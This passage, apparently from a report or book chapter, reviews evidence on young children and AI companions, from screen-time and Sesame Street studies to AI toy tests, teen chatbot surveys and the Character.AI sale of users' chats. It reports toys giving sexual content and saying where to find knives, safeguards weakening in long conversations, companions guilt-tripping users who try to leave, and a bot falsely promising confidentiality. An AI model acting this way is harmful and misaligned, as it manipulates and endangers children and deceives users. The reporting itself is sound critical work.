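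If screens do slow children's language development, a plausible reason is that families talk less when screens are on. For *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk*, Brushe, Haag and colleagues (2024) had children in 220 Australian families wear a small recorder in a vest for sixteen hours, once every six months. Software counted adults' words, the child's own sounds and the exchanges between them, and researchers listened to the recordings for the sound of screens. At age three, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer sounds from the child and 1.1 fewer exchanges.

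The average three-year-old had 172 minutes of screen time a day, which Brushe and colleagues estimate could mean hearing 1,139 fewer words and having 194 fewer exchanges. The children heard about 16,300 words and had 734 exchanges on an average day, so the loss of exchanges would be proportionally much larger. But these results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before the researchers accounted for factors such as the mother's education and the number of children at home, screen time at three had no clear link with exchanges, and children with more screen time made slightly more sounds. The recordings also don't show whether screen time caused the reduction in talk. A father with a migraine, for example, may turn on the television and talk less because of the migraine.

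### When television arrived

American cities got television at different times, partly because the federal regulator stopped issuing new station licences between 1948 and 1952. As a result, some children had television throughout their preschool years while others of the same age in other cities had none, a difference that researchers couldn't easily create in an experiment. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used this difference to study the test scores of pupils in 1965.

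The study's best estimate was that each extra year of television before school raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The results ruled out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The benefits seemed largest for children whose families didn't mainly speak English at home and for those whose mothers had not finished high school, perhaps because television exposed them to more language than they would otherwise have heard. The study avoids much of the confounding in the surveys because parents did not decide when their city got a station. But it covers only test scores and 1950s television, when the whole family shared a set with a few channels.

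*Sesame Street* was a more deliberate attempt at teaching, intended to prepare poorer children for school. Troseth and colleagues note that many people at first doubted that television could do this. When the programme began in 1969, many areas received it badly because the local station broadcast on frequencies that were hard to pick up. In *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared children in areas with good and bad reception. Children who could get the programme at preschool age were more likely to be in the right school year for their age later, and the effect was stronger for boys, for Black children and in poor areas.

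Kearney and Levine found no clear effect on how much education these children completed or how they did at work. They also knew only who could receive the programme, not who watched it. Still, their result fits better with the view that content matters, and that a good programme does most for children who have the fewest other chances to learn the same things. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that television itself damages small children.

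These results don't refute the Canadian and Japanese studies. The economists looked at schoolchildren and adolescents, many of whom had first watched at three or four, while Takahashi and colleagues asked about one-year-olds. An early delay could also disappear by the time a child takes a test at fourteen.

### Sensitive periods

Researchers worry more about one-year-olds than ten-year-olds because of sensitive periods, stages of development when an experience has larger or more lasting effects than it would later. The Mandarin experiment seems to show one. Five hours with Mandarin speakers changed what nine-month-olds could hear, and few adults would benefit as much from the same amount of time. But Kuhl and colleagues tested the babies no more than twelve days after the last session, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the change lasted.

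The best-known evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which American researchers began in Romania in 2000. It enrolled 136 children aged six to thirty-one months who lived in institutions, and a lottery assigned half of them to foster families. At four and a half, the children assigned to foster care had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay in institutions. Children who had always lived with their own families averaged about 109.

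Children who moved to foster families before the age of about two generally recovered better than those who moved later, particularly in forming secure attachments. There is a sensitive period if the same good home helps more at eighteen months than at thirty. The lottery determined which children got a foster family but not their age at placement, so the evidence about timing is weaker than the evidence that foster care helped. Children who moved later still benefited in some respects, so a sensitive period is not an absolute cutoff.

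The findings from Romanian institutions are poor evidence that a toddler with a tablet risks similar damage, though people sometimes cite them that way. In the institutions, a few staff on changing shifts looked after many children, who often had nobody to comfort them or talk with them for most of the day. The three-year-olds whom Brushe and colleagues recorded had nearly three hours of screen time and still had over seven hundred exchanges a day. Ordinary media use takes up part of a day that otherwise includes plenty of care. The Romanian findings would be relevant to AI companions only if adults left nearly all of a small child's care to one.

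### Where the field stands in 2026

In a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Roberta Vasconcellos and colleagues combined 117 studies that followed children over time. They found that more screen use led to slightly more emotional and behavioural problems, and that children with such problems went on to use screens slightly more. The two effects were about the same size.

Research on thinking and language is less consistent. *Screen Use, Child Development and Family Involvement in Children Aged 2–7 Years*, a systematic review, covers nine studies of cognitive development, many of which linked longer screen time to difficulties. Parents can't rely on the label "educational". In one of the studies, children who used educational material had better self-control, but in another, children who used educational apps were worse at planning and controlling their behaviour.

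How researchers group children can also affect the result. *Screen Exposure and Early Childhood Development in Resource-Limited Regions* found that children who first used screens before their first birthday were no more likely to have cognitive or language delays than those who started later or not at all, but were more likely to have motor delays. The rate of motor delay was 28 per cent among these early starters, 27 per cent among children with no exposure, and 9 per cent among those who started between twelve and eighteen months. It would be hasty to conclude from these figures that early screen use causes motor delays, or that starting between twelve and eighteen months prevents them.

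Paediatricians' advice has changed accordingly. In 2016 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended no more than an hour a day for children aged two to five, and advised against screens for the youngest children except for video chat. Its January 2026 guidance sets no such limit, according to EdSurge's *New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (2026), includes AI and interactive agents among the things children now live with, and calls screen time "just the tip of the iceberg". In its announcement, AAP (2026), the academy puts more weight on how companies design their products, most of which it thinks are built to increase engagement and profit.

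Under a limit on minutes, an hour of video chat with a grandmother counts the same as an hour of autoplaying cartoons, though the two have little in common. Dropping the limit doesn't mean the academy thinks unlimited screen time is safe.

### From television to a talking rabbit

The experiments on contingent response give some reason to expect that Nora, at two, could learn words from her rabbit, because it would answer her and she could come to expect an answer. They do not show whether she would learn as much from it as from a person, since none of them compared a responsive person with a responsive program.

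The worry about lost conversation carries over more directly from television to AI companions, because it depends on what the machine replaces, not on whether it answers. Nora loses little if she talks to the rabbit on a car journey that would have been silent. But if she asks it the forty questions a day that she used to ask her father, she may lose many exchanges with him, and a rabbit that answers well would replace more of them than a television could. No one knows whether exchanges with the rabbit would make up for this.

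Education researcher Todd Grindal argues in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, a 2026 essay for the World Economic Forum, that small children learn patience and compromise from playmates who want the same toy. He worries that a companion that never refuses or leaves would give them no such practice. He recalls Winthrop and Luella Kellogg, who raised a young chimpanzee with their baby son in the 1930s and stopped after nine months because the boy had begun to behave like the chimpanzee.

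One boy and one chimpanzee prove very little about AI. Grindal is more convincing in predicting that engineers will shorten the pauses in a machine's speech, improve its voice and give it a memory of past chats. Those changes would make AI companions more like a live partner in the respect that *Skype Me!* found important. But the television and screen studies above measured words, test scores, milestones and behaviour. None followed a child who had spent years confiding in something that remembered her, so they don't show whether such a child would be worse at making friends.

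The studies don't show that Felix is better off either. His parents have kept him away from AI companions but not from screens, and he may watch cartoons for two hours while Nora talks to her rabbit. The research gives no reason to think that his two hours are safer than hers. If he spends them playing with his sister instead, he benefits from her company, but that depends on his family having the time for it, not just on his having no AI companion.

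A legislature that wanted to ban companions for small children could cite this research as a reason for caution in the first two years, when the associations with delay look strongest and parents' talk matters most, but not as proof of harm. Likewise, a company could not cite *Sesame Street* as proof that its companion educates children. The makers of *Sesame Street* set out to teach particular skills, and every child who watched saw the same programme, so researchers could check what it taught. A companion says something different to each child, which would make that check much harder.

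## What is known about children who use AI toys and chatbots?

Researchers have only recently begun to study how young children use AI toys and chatbots. A team at the University of Cambridge knew of only seven relevant studies of AI toys and young children, none of which looked directly at toddlers, according to the online magazine DESIblitz. Much of the other evidence comes from consumer groups, whose adult testers ask the toys awkward questions and write down the answers. These tests show what a toy can say, but not what children would ask it or how its answers would affect them.

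### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

The Cambridge researchers filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Curio's soft toy Gabbo at children's centres in London, and then interviewed each child and a parent. The children drew during the interviews, which helped them talk about the toy. The study concentrated on poorer areas, and the researchers kept it small so that they could examine the play closely.

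The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes failed exchanges between children and Gabbo, an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, told the child not to worry because it was "a happy little bot", and asked what to talk about next. The researchers note that this may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo responded with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". When another child offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. The toy also mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to listen.

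Some of these faults will probably become rarer as companies improve their products, so we can learn little from them about a lifelong companion that works as its maker promises. Fixing them would not remove the worry of Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, that children may start to tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling a grown-up. If Gabbo had heard "I'm sad" correctly and comforted the child well, the child might have been more likely to go to it the next time.

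The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautions that this may only reflect their vivid imaginations. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, points out that children have told secrets to teddy bears for generations and that researchers regard such attachments as healthy. He thinks the new problem is what the bear says back. Jason Yip, a researcher at the University of Washington, says that a child with an ordinary bear imagines both sides of the conversation, whereas an AI toy supplies its own imitation of imagination.

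Yip and his colleagues gave three Curio toys to eight children aged six to eleven over two sessions. The University of Washington reports that the children began with questions such as "What is your name?" and were delighted when one toy said its favourite number was seven. But the toys often failed to answer harder questions. One child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times", and the children later called the toys ugly and evil and joked about throwing them into the sea. So children don't automatically become attached to AI toys, at least when the toys work this badly. Two sessions are too few to show whether the children would have lost interest in the toys or grown fond of them at home.

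Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent said she would buy Gabbo if it was for sale. The study didn't test this, since the researchers didn't measure the children's language before and after. The researchers recommend safeguards rather than getting rid of the toys. These include limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend them or confide in them, clearer labels and privacy policies, and tighter control over which companies can build AI models into toys. They also urge manufacturers to test toys with children before selling them, and parents to join in the play and keep the toy in a shared room.

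### Learning from a machine that asks questions

In *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (2021), education researcher Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 90 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a smart speaker. Both asked questions during the story and responded to the children's answers. The speaker's questions helped the children understand the story as much as the adult's did.

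The children spoke more intelligibly to the speaker, but gave the adult longer and more relevant answers, with more varied words. A parent who cares only whether the child followed the story might be satisfied with either, but the adult seems to have an advantage if the parent also wants the child to practise talking.

*Dialogue With a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (2022) reports a second experiment, in which Xu and colleagues assigned 117 children of the same ages to one of four groups. Either an adult or a smart speaker read the story, with or without questions. The questions improved comprehension and kept the children's talk on the story, whether the adult or the smart speaker asked them.

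These experiments give the best reason to expect that a child could learn from a talking rabbit, because the researchers assigned children to the speaker at random. But they wrote the speaker's questions in advance to suit one story. A companion that makes up its replies has no prepared questions, and might stray from the story or get it wrong. The experiments also measured one reading session, in which the speaker acted as a teacher, so they provide little evidence about a machine that a child treats as a friend.

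### Does the child think it feels, or knows?

Watching a girl kiss Gabbo doesn't show whether she believes that it loves her or is pretending, as she does with a doll. In a summary given as background to a product review, Common Sense Media states that children aged five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, while those aged six to twelve may understand what AI is. The summary does not cover what children who know that a toy is a machine think it can feel.

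An older experiment suggests that children with this knowledge can still believe the machine has feelings. For *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged nine, twelve and fifteen spend fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot. An adult then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it objected. In long interviews afterwards, most of the children said the robot was intelligent, had feelings, and could be a friend and keep a secret. They thought it was wrong to hurt the robot psychologically but fine to buy and sell it. The fifteen-year-olds held such views less often than the younger children, but more than half still did.

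Hidden operators controlled that robot, so the children were in a sense right that an intelligent being was talking to them. Companies can now sell products that behave similarly without an operator. But the experiment measured only what children concluded after about 15 minutes, and a child who had lived with an AI companion since she was two might come to see it as more alive or less alive than they did.

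Teenagers may value a chatbot because they think it has no feelings. Berkane and colleagues, who compared Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, cite earlier research in which teenagers expected conversational programs to be good listeners because they lack emotion, and to keep secrets because they aren't part of the human social world. Expecting a chatbot to keep secrets is risky when a company stores the conversation.

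Children can overestimate what a chatbot knows even when they understand that it is a machine. Berkane and colleagues cite one study in which middle school pupils thought that a chatbot is always correct, and another in which children trusted such systems too much. In their own collection, a teenager wrote that if the AI predicted they would fail to reach a goal, they believed it, because it knew better than they did. This mistake seems more serious than believing that a machine has feelings, because it could make a child give up an ambition, while the other might make her waste sympathy on a toy.

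### What testers got the toys to say

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, publishes a report on dangerous toys before Christmas each year. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's first tests of AI toys. The group bought four, but one could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, in short exchanges and in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

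In short exchanges, all three toys mostly avoided the mature topics or sent the user to an adult. The teddy bear Kumma, made by FoloToy, did much worse in longer conversations. After the researchers mentioned a sexual topic, it described sexual practices they had not brought up and asked about the user's preferences. It also said where to find knives, pills and matches. A four-year-old might well ask where to find matches, though she is unlikely to ask about sexual practices. The robot Miko 3 also said where to find matches, although the researchers had set the user's age to five.

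The group tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports most of the results, and *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports what the researchers found when they returned to Miko 3.

| Toy | Results in 2025 | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Sexually explicit in long conversations; said where to find knives and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
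| Miko 3 | Said where to find matches | Protested less than before when a conversation ended; parents can switch the chatbot off |
| Grok (Curio) | Refused most questions about dangerous objects | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit again; said where to find bleach and knives |
| AI Panda (GoLabs) | – | Sexually explicit; listed ten places to look for knives |
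| Kamomo (Ropet) | – | Photographed a researcher while a setting meant to prevent photos was on |

Hinduja treats Kumma as proof that public scrutiny works. After the 2025 report, FoloToy stopped selling the bear and audited it, and OpenAI, whose model the bear used, suspended the company. When the bear returned to sale, it no longer gave instructions for lighting a fire or talked about sex. The bunny is a counterexample, because it failed again a year after its maker said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review. New toys also keep arriving, and a coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 on Amazon's American site in November 2026, shortly before Amazon removed many of them.

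Product tests can prove that a toy is capable of giving a bad answer, but they are a poor guide to how often a child would hear one. Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27 per cent of AI toys' outputs in its tests unsuitable for children. That percentage depends on the questions, and a tester who keeps asking about drugs will get more bad answers than a child who asks for a story. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that NBC News coaxed a plush cat into describing historical atrocities in detail, a result that also depended on the questions. Murray and colleagues note that a toy may respond differently when somebody repeats the question, so a toy that passes a test may still give a child unsuitable answers later.

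A companion would differ most from an ordinary toy in its long conversations, and in both years some toys' safeguards weakened as a conversation went on. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A lifelong companion might avoid this by starting a new conversation each day with notes on earlier ones, but nobody has tested a toy with years of such notes. In 2025, Miko 3 in its ordinary mode could not remember a researcher's favourite colour from one remark to the next.

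Two of the toys in the 2025 tests sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving. This might affect a child more strongly if she believes the toy has feelings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of research mainly on adults, cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave, such as reproaching them for neglect. De Freitas argues that this works on people's wish to look after others as well as their wish for comfort. Most six-year-olds feel sorry for a crying baby, and a toy that sounds hurt could exploit that sympathy without saying anything a content filter would catch.

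### What teenagers report

Teenagers can describe their own experiences, which makes them easier to study than small children. In the 2026 survey by Hinduja and Patchin, nearly half of the teenagers who had used a chatbot, or a little under 30 per cent of all those surveyed, reported at least one harmful experience. These included manipulation, inappropriate conversations and encouragement towards self-harm.

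The figure is alarming but hard to interpret. It groups teenagers who once got a crude joke from a chatbot with teenagers whom a chatbot urged to hurt themselves. We also can't tell from it how many had similar experiences with people online over the same period, or whether the harm lasted. The survey questioned teenagers only once, so it can't show whether those who used chatbots became worse off than those who didn't.

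In the study of Reddit posts, teenagers mentioned benefits in 40 per cent of their posts and risks in 31 per cent, while parents mentioned benefits in 30 per cent and risks in 69 per cent. Parents wrote most often about sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, which came up in 47 per cent of their posts but only 6 per cent of teenagers' posts. The risk teenagers raised most often was becoming attached or dependent, which came up in 19 per cent of their posts and 16 per cent of parents' posts.

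Some of the benefits they described were substantial. One teenager said regular talks with a chatbot had greatly eased their depression. Another realised while talking to one that what they had thought was bullying was sexual assault. A third practised small talk in a dating simulator and felt less nervous with people afterwards. A few parents described younger or disabled children who did well with AI, including an autistic child who could keep a conversation going with it and a five-year-old who spoke more fluently to it than to other children.

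The harms could be just as serious. One teenager described a session of about forty hours over two days without sleep or food. Another, during a service outage, asked how to hold back thoughts of suicide without the chatbot. The support was apparently helping, but the teenager had come to rely on something that could fail. In each group, about 9 per cent of posts described time with AI replacing time with people. Parents feared mainly that their children would stop confiding in them, while teenagers also wrote about losing contact with friends and partners.

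These percentages are shares of Reddit posts, so they don't measure how common each experience is among teenagers. People post when something has gone unusually well or badly, and a boy who chats with a bot for ten minutes a week has little reason to write about it. There was also only moderate agreement between the language model that sorted the posts and human coders about which posts described emotional support as a benefit. A teenager who says that a chatbot cured their loneliness may be right, but the cause may also have been something else, such as a new friend at school.

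Parents who check a teenager's chats may also look for the wrong thing. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which parents rated single events, such as a mention of flirting, as high risk, while child development experts looked for patterns over time. Supervision appeared in 37 per cent of the parenting posts. Taking part in the conversation, which is close to what the Cambridge researchers recommend for younger children, appeared in only 3 per cent.

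### Adults, followed for weeks and months

Researchers have followed adult users for longer, and their results are relevant to how a companion might affect someone over time. De Freitas, who ran several of the experiments, finds good evidence that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness. In one study it did so about as well as talking to a human stranger. The relief returned with each day's use over a week but did not build up. In another study, messaging a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than messaging a chatbot, though the human pairs had briefly met first.

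De Freitas regards two studies of adults as the strongest behind the worry that AI companions weaken social skills or replace human contact. One was a four-week randomised trial, and the other was a twelve-month panel that questioned the same people repeatedly. Neither had a comparison group without AI. In the trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT, some by text and some by voice, with different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less at the end.

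People were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot but chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, which would have shown whether loneliness changed over those weeks for other reasons, such as better weather. The panel covers a year, which is long enough to see whether heavy users withdraw from their friends, but it also lacks people who avoided AI, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed.

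A six-week study of university students did include a group without an app. Students given a companion designed for wellbeing felt better and more connected to their university than that group did. This is encouraging, but the study compared the companion only with no app, so it doesn't show whether a weekly walk with another student would have helped more. All these adults had also learned to make friends before they used a companion. A child with a lifelong companion would still be learning to make friends while using it, so she might gain more from it or depend on it more heavily than they did.

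### A month with simulated children

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked around the lack of long studies by simulating users. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, they tested six language models with invented characters in four age groups, from early childhood (three to six) to emerging adulthood (19 to 29). Each character had a low, moderate or high level of psychological vulnerability. They simulated 432 relationships, each lasting 30 days. For each day, the software made up a scene, updated the character's state of mind, and scored the companion's behaviour from 0 (least safe) to 4 (safest).

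The companions scored worst with emerging adults, at about 2.64, and next worst with small children, at 2.91. The two age groups in between both averaged about 3.17. One of the companions' lowest scores with small children was for how they handled their own authority, which matters if children tend to believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate safety. They measured the share of relationships that kept an average score at least as high as their first day's score. By day 30 this share had fallen from 100 per cent to between 38 and 56 per cent, depending on the model. But random variation in the scores would produce a similar fall. If many people each roll a die thirty times, about half will end with an average below their first roll. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show that the companions got worse, though the product tests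 are separate evidence that safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

Simulated users are weak evidence about children for a more basic reason. A simulated four-year-old reacts as the software predicts a four-year-old would, and the researchers chose which risks to look for based on existing theories of development. Shen and colleagues say the results agree with those theories, but this agreement is not independent confirmation. The simulation also leaves out siblings who want a turn, bedtimes, and the chance that a child will get bored and ignore the toy for a month. It can show how a companion behaves when a user seems to depend on it, but not whether a real child would come to depend on it or what would happen to her if she did.

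### Years of use from infancy

No study has measured how years of use from infancy affect a child. The Cambridge children played with Gabbo at a children's centre, and Hinduja notes that an afternoon's observation can't show what a year of ordinary use does. Even a year is much shorter than the sixteen Nora spends with her rabbit. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, told Daily Voice that the long-term effects won't all be known until the first generation raised with AI companions grows up.

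Some questions could be answered in much less than eighteen years. Researchers could recruit families who already want an AI toy and draw lots to decide who gets it now and who waits six months. If the children in both groups wore small recorders, as the Australian children did in the study of screens and family talk, researchers could measure whether the toy reduced or increased conversation with parents. They could also interview the children to see whether their beliefs about the toy changed as they got used to it. The trial would need safe toys and parents willing to have their homes recorded.

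Learning how a companion that remembers someone's childhood affects her at twenty would be much harder. Few parents would let researchers decide at random whether their child grew up with one, so researchers would have to compare families like Nora's with families like Felix's, which chose differently and probably differ in other ways too. And because companies keep replacing their models, parents would be deciding about a different product by the time the results were available.

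## Does growing up with a lifelong companion narrow a child's future?

Parents of a two-year-old can't wait for a study of adults who grew up with lifelong AI companions, so for now the case against these companions has to rest on how they would probably affect a child over the years. *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, an essay in After Babel, a newsletter on technology and childhood, proposes that we treat any technology that radically alters childhood as harmful until someone shows it to be safe. This is a sensible rule for parents deciding whether to buy a companion, since they lose little by waiting a year. But it doesn't show that buying one wrongs the child. To show that, a critic needs an argument about what the child will lack as an adult.

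### The argument in steps

Applied to Nora, the argument from the threshold right goes like this:

1. A lifelong companion will change the abilities or options that Nora has as an adult.
2. In at least one respect, the change will be a loss.
3. The loss will leave her without an adequate capacity to run her own life, or without an adequate range of ways to live.
4. She won't be able to make up the loss at eighteen with reasonable effort.
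5. A better companion, used with more care, would cause the same loss.
6. Nothing the companion gives her justifies the loss.

If all six are true, her parents violate her right to an open future by giving her a lifelong companion.

Few would deny that a companion Nora talks to for sixteen years will change her. To judge whether the change is a loss, we have to compare her with a Nora who has the same parents and lives in the same street but has no companion. We can't compare her with a Nora whom nobody shaped because, as Feinberg saw, there is no such person.

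The argument needs the premise about better design because its conclusion is that the upbringing is at fault, not just the product. Knox and colleagues count people as harmed if a companion leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. If Nora is worse off than she would have been with a better companion, but no worse off than with none, the product is at fault. The upbringing is at fault only if every companion a company could realistically build would leave her worse off than having none.

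### Attachment to something that needs nothing

A friend who listens to Nora's troubles will expect her to listen in return, but an AI companion has no troubles to share. Huntington describes the relationship as one that feels real to the user but isn't reciprocal, since the user has only the illusion of being loved. If Nora took most of her worries to a companion, she might reach eighteen used to receiving care but with little practice at giving it. That would make her a worse friend, partner or parent, and most of the lives she might choose involve being at least one of these.

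Stein (2024), in *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, takes this worry furthest. He argues that saying something makes the speaker answerable for it. A shopkeeper who hangs up a "closed" sign and keeps selling owes people an explanation, but a machine that produces the same word doesn't. He fears that the first generation raised mainly by machines might be unable to see themselves as the same species as their ancestors. This seems far-fetched for Nora, who has two parents and a class full of children, and Stein argues from the philosophy of language, not from studies of children. But he is right that Nora can't hold a companion to its word.

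Some companions on sale act as if they need the user. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers, though nobody could check the posters' ages. One user valued a chatbot because it never asked for anything in return. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. De Freitas suggests that people who feel responsible for an AI may give it care they would otherwise give to friends, but nobody has tested this yet.

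Nora could probably make up for a lack of practice at looking after others later. Plenty of people never look after anybody until they have a baby, and most of them manage. Catching up would be much harder if the companion had crowded out nearly everyone else in her childhood. Designers can easily stop a companion from pretending to need the child, and De Freitas recommends dropping guilt appeals and simulated distress while keeping the empathy and constant availability. They can't give a companion real needs, but a child can get practice by looking after a little brother or a dog.

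### Less practice at quarrels

Suppose Nora, aged six, and her friend both want to be the horse in a game. They shout, the friend goes home, and the next day one of them has to try to make up. Grindal fears that children would miss this practice with a companion that always gives way. He adds that small children come to resemble their companions, as parents notice when a child comes home using a classmate's phrases. In the Reddit posts, one user wrote that a chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations.

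Nobody has shown that growing up with a lifelong AI companion narrows the futures of children in general. The best studies of social withdrawal followed adults and had no comparison group without AI. After Babel confidently predicts that companions will replace children's relationships with people, though it also calls the research "very sparse". It fairly points out that studies finding benefits usually compared AI with watching YouTube or being alone, not with human company. Grindal notes that 80 per cent of teenagers put real friends first. Time with a companion can also help someone connect with other people. One Reddit user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt.

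Much depends on what the companion replaces. Nora is at school with other children for most of the day, so half an hour with her companion in the evening would still leave her plenty of chances to quarrel with them. A girl who is taught at home, has no siblings and talks to a companion all afternoon might have hardly any chances to quarrel with other children.

Adults can learn to handle conflict, and many do when they first share a flat. But learning this is harder than learning to swim at thirty, because it requires other people to be patient, and someone who dreads quarrels will avoid the practice. Nobody knows whether there is a sensitive period for learning to handle conflict.

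Some remedies would leave children more time for friends. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research, lists natural stopping points in conversations and prompts to reconnect with people offline. Companies may not want stopping points, since Knox and colleagues note that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Designers could also make a companion disagree with Nora, but she would risk nothing by arguing with it, because it would stay whatever she said. If they made it threaten to leave so that she had something to lose, they would be manipulating her again.

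### Tastes and beliefs that a company chose

Suppose Nora's AI companion, a rabbit, answers a little more warmly when she mentions animals and a little more briefly when she asks about engines. At fourteen she wants to be a vet, though she might have wanted that anyway. The company might have created this difference in the rabbit's replies on purpose, to sell her something, or by accident, because its training rewarded replies that children liked. Her parents couldn't tell whether the rabbit had influenced her, because they can't know what she would have wanted without it.

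Nora has no complaint merely because she wants to be a vet, as long as she can still think about what she wants. The more serious worry is that she will get little practice at examining her own views if a companion agrees with whatever she says, or always has an answer before she has formed one. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), which approaches design through children's rights, calls such patterns "affirmation loops" and asks companies to encourage reflection instead. *AI-Mediated Self* (Mun and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and selfhood, reports a related concern that when AI helps with tasks that define who someone is, it may replace self-exploration with generic stories at a critical stage of development.

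The review of youth safety describes an Asian girl who tried to get an image generator to picture her as an Asian astrophysicist. She couldn't, and eventually accepted a white figure as her future self. In the Reddit posts, one user felt their personality drifting towards a character they played in an app. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Nora would be especially exposed to this confusion, because she can't remember being three and her companion has a record of it. If it told her she had always been afraid of water, she might well believe it.

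These are individual stories, and the broader evidence is limited. In Shen and colleagues' study of simulated relationships, the companions' lowest score on any of 24 measures was about 1.9 out of 4, for promoting autonomy in users aged 19 to 29. Nora would join that age group soon after she took over her account. But simulated users are weak evidence about real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on companions' social and psychological effects mixed. According to the report, supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by giving people confidence, but emotional dependence can weaken it.

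Nora could later drop a taste or a belief, as many people drop their parents' politics, but a habit of consulting the companion before making up her mind would be harder to break. She would lack the independent judgement she needed to notice the problem.

Better design could help a great deal. A companion can ask Nora what she thinks before it answers, explain why other people disagree, or send her to a teacher. Its maker can publish the instructions that set its character so outsiders can check them. But the maker can also change those instructions the following week, while a novelist can't rewrite a book that a girl has been reading since she was two. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, a philosophical article that compares chatbots with novels and video games, argues that companies are responsible for harm from chatbots because they keep some control after release and can monitor users.

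### A record that began before she could agree

By eighteen, Nora would have told her companion about her fears, crushes and family rows, and a company would have kept them in a file her parents started. Adults normally decide who knows such things about them. Nora could decide this from then on, but somebody else would already have decided it for her first sixteen years with the companion.

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a companion app popular with teenagers, shows what can happen to such records. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims on them. On 14 November it chose an opening bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts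 Tuesday*, reports that the company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The bidder offered $10 million for the platform and the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The sale also included the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged.

The agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that it depended on a court order that would move the chats without users' further consent. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms. Oregon's announcement, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), adds that the buyer would not have had to honour requests to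 delete data.

According to the California attorney general, Character.AI had promised users that it would not sell their data. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers that whatever they shared "stays just between you and me". The bot called this a promise, but it could not bind the company, let alone a buyer. Stein's point about machines and answerability therefore matters in practice for a child who confides in a chatbot.

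On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Users' information will move with the platform so they can keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and associated data of users under eighteen will not. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

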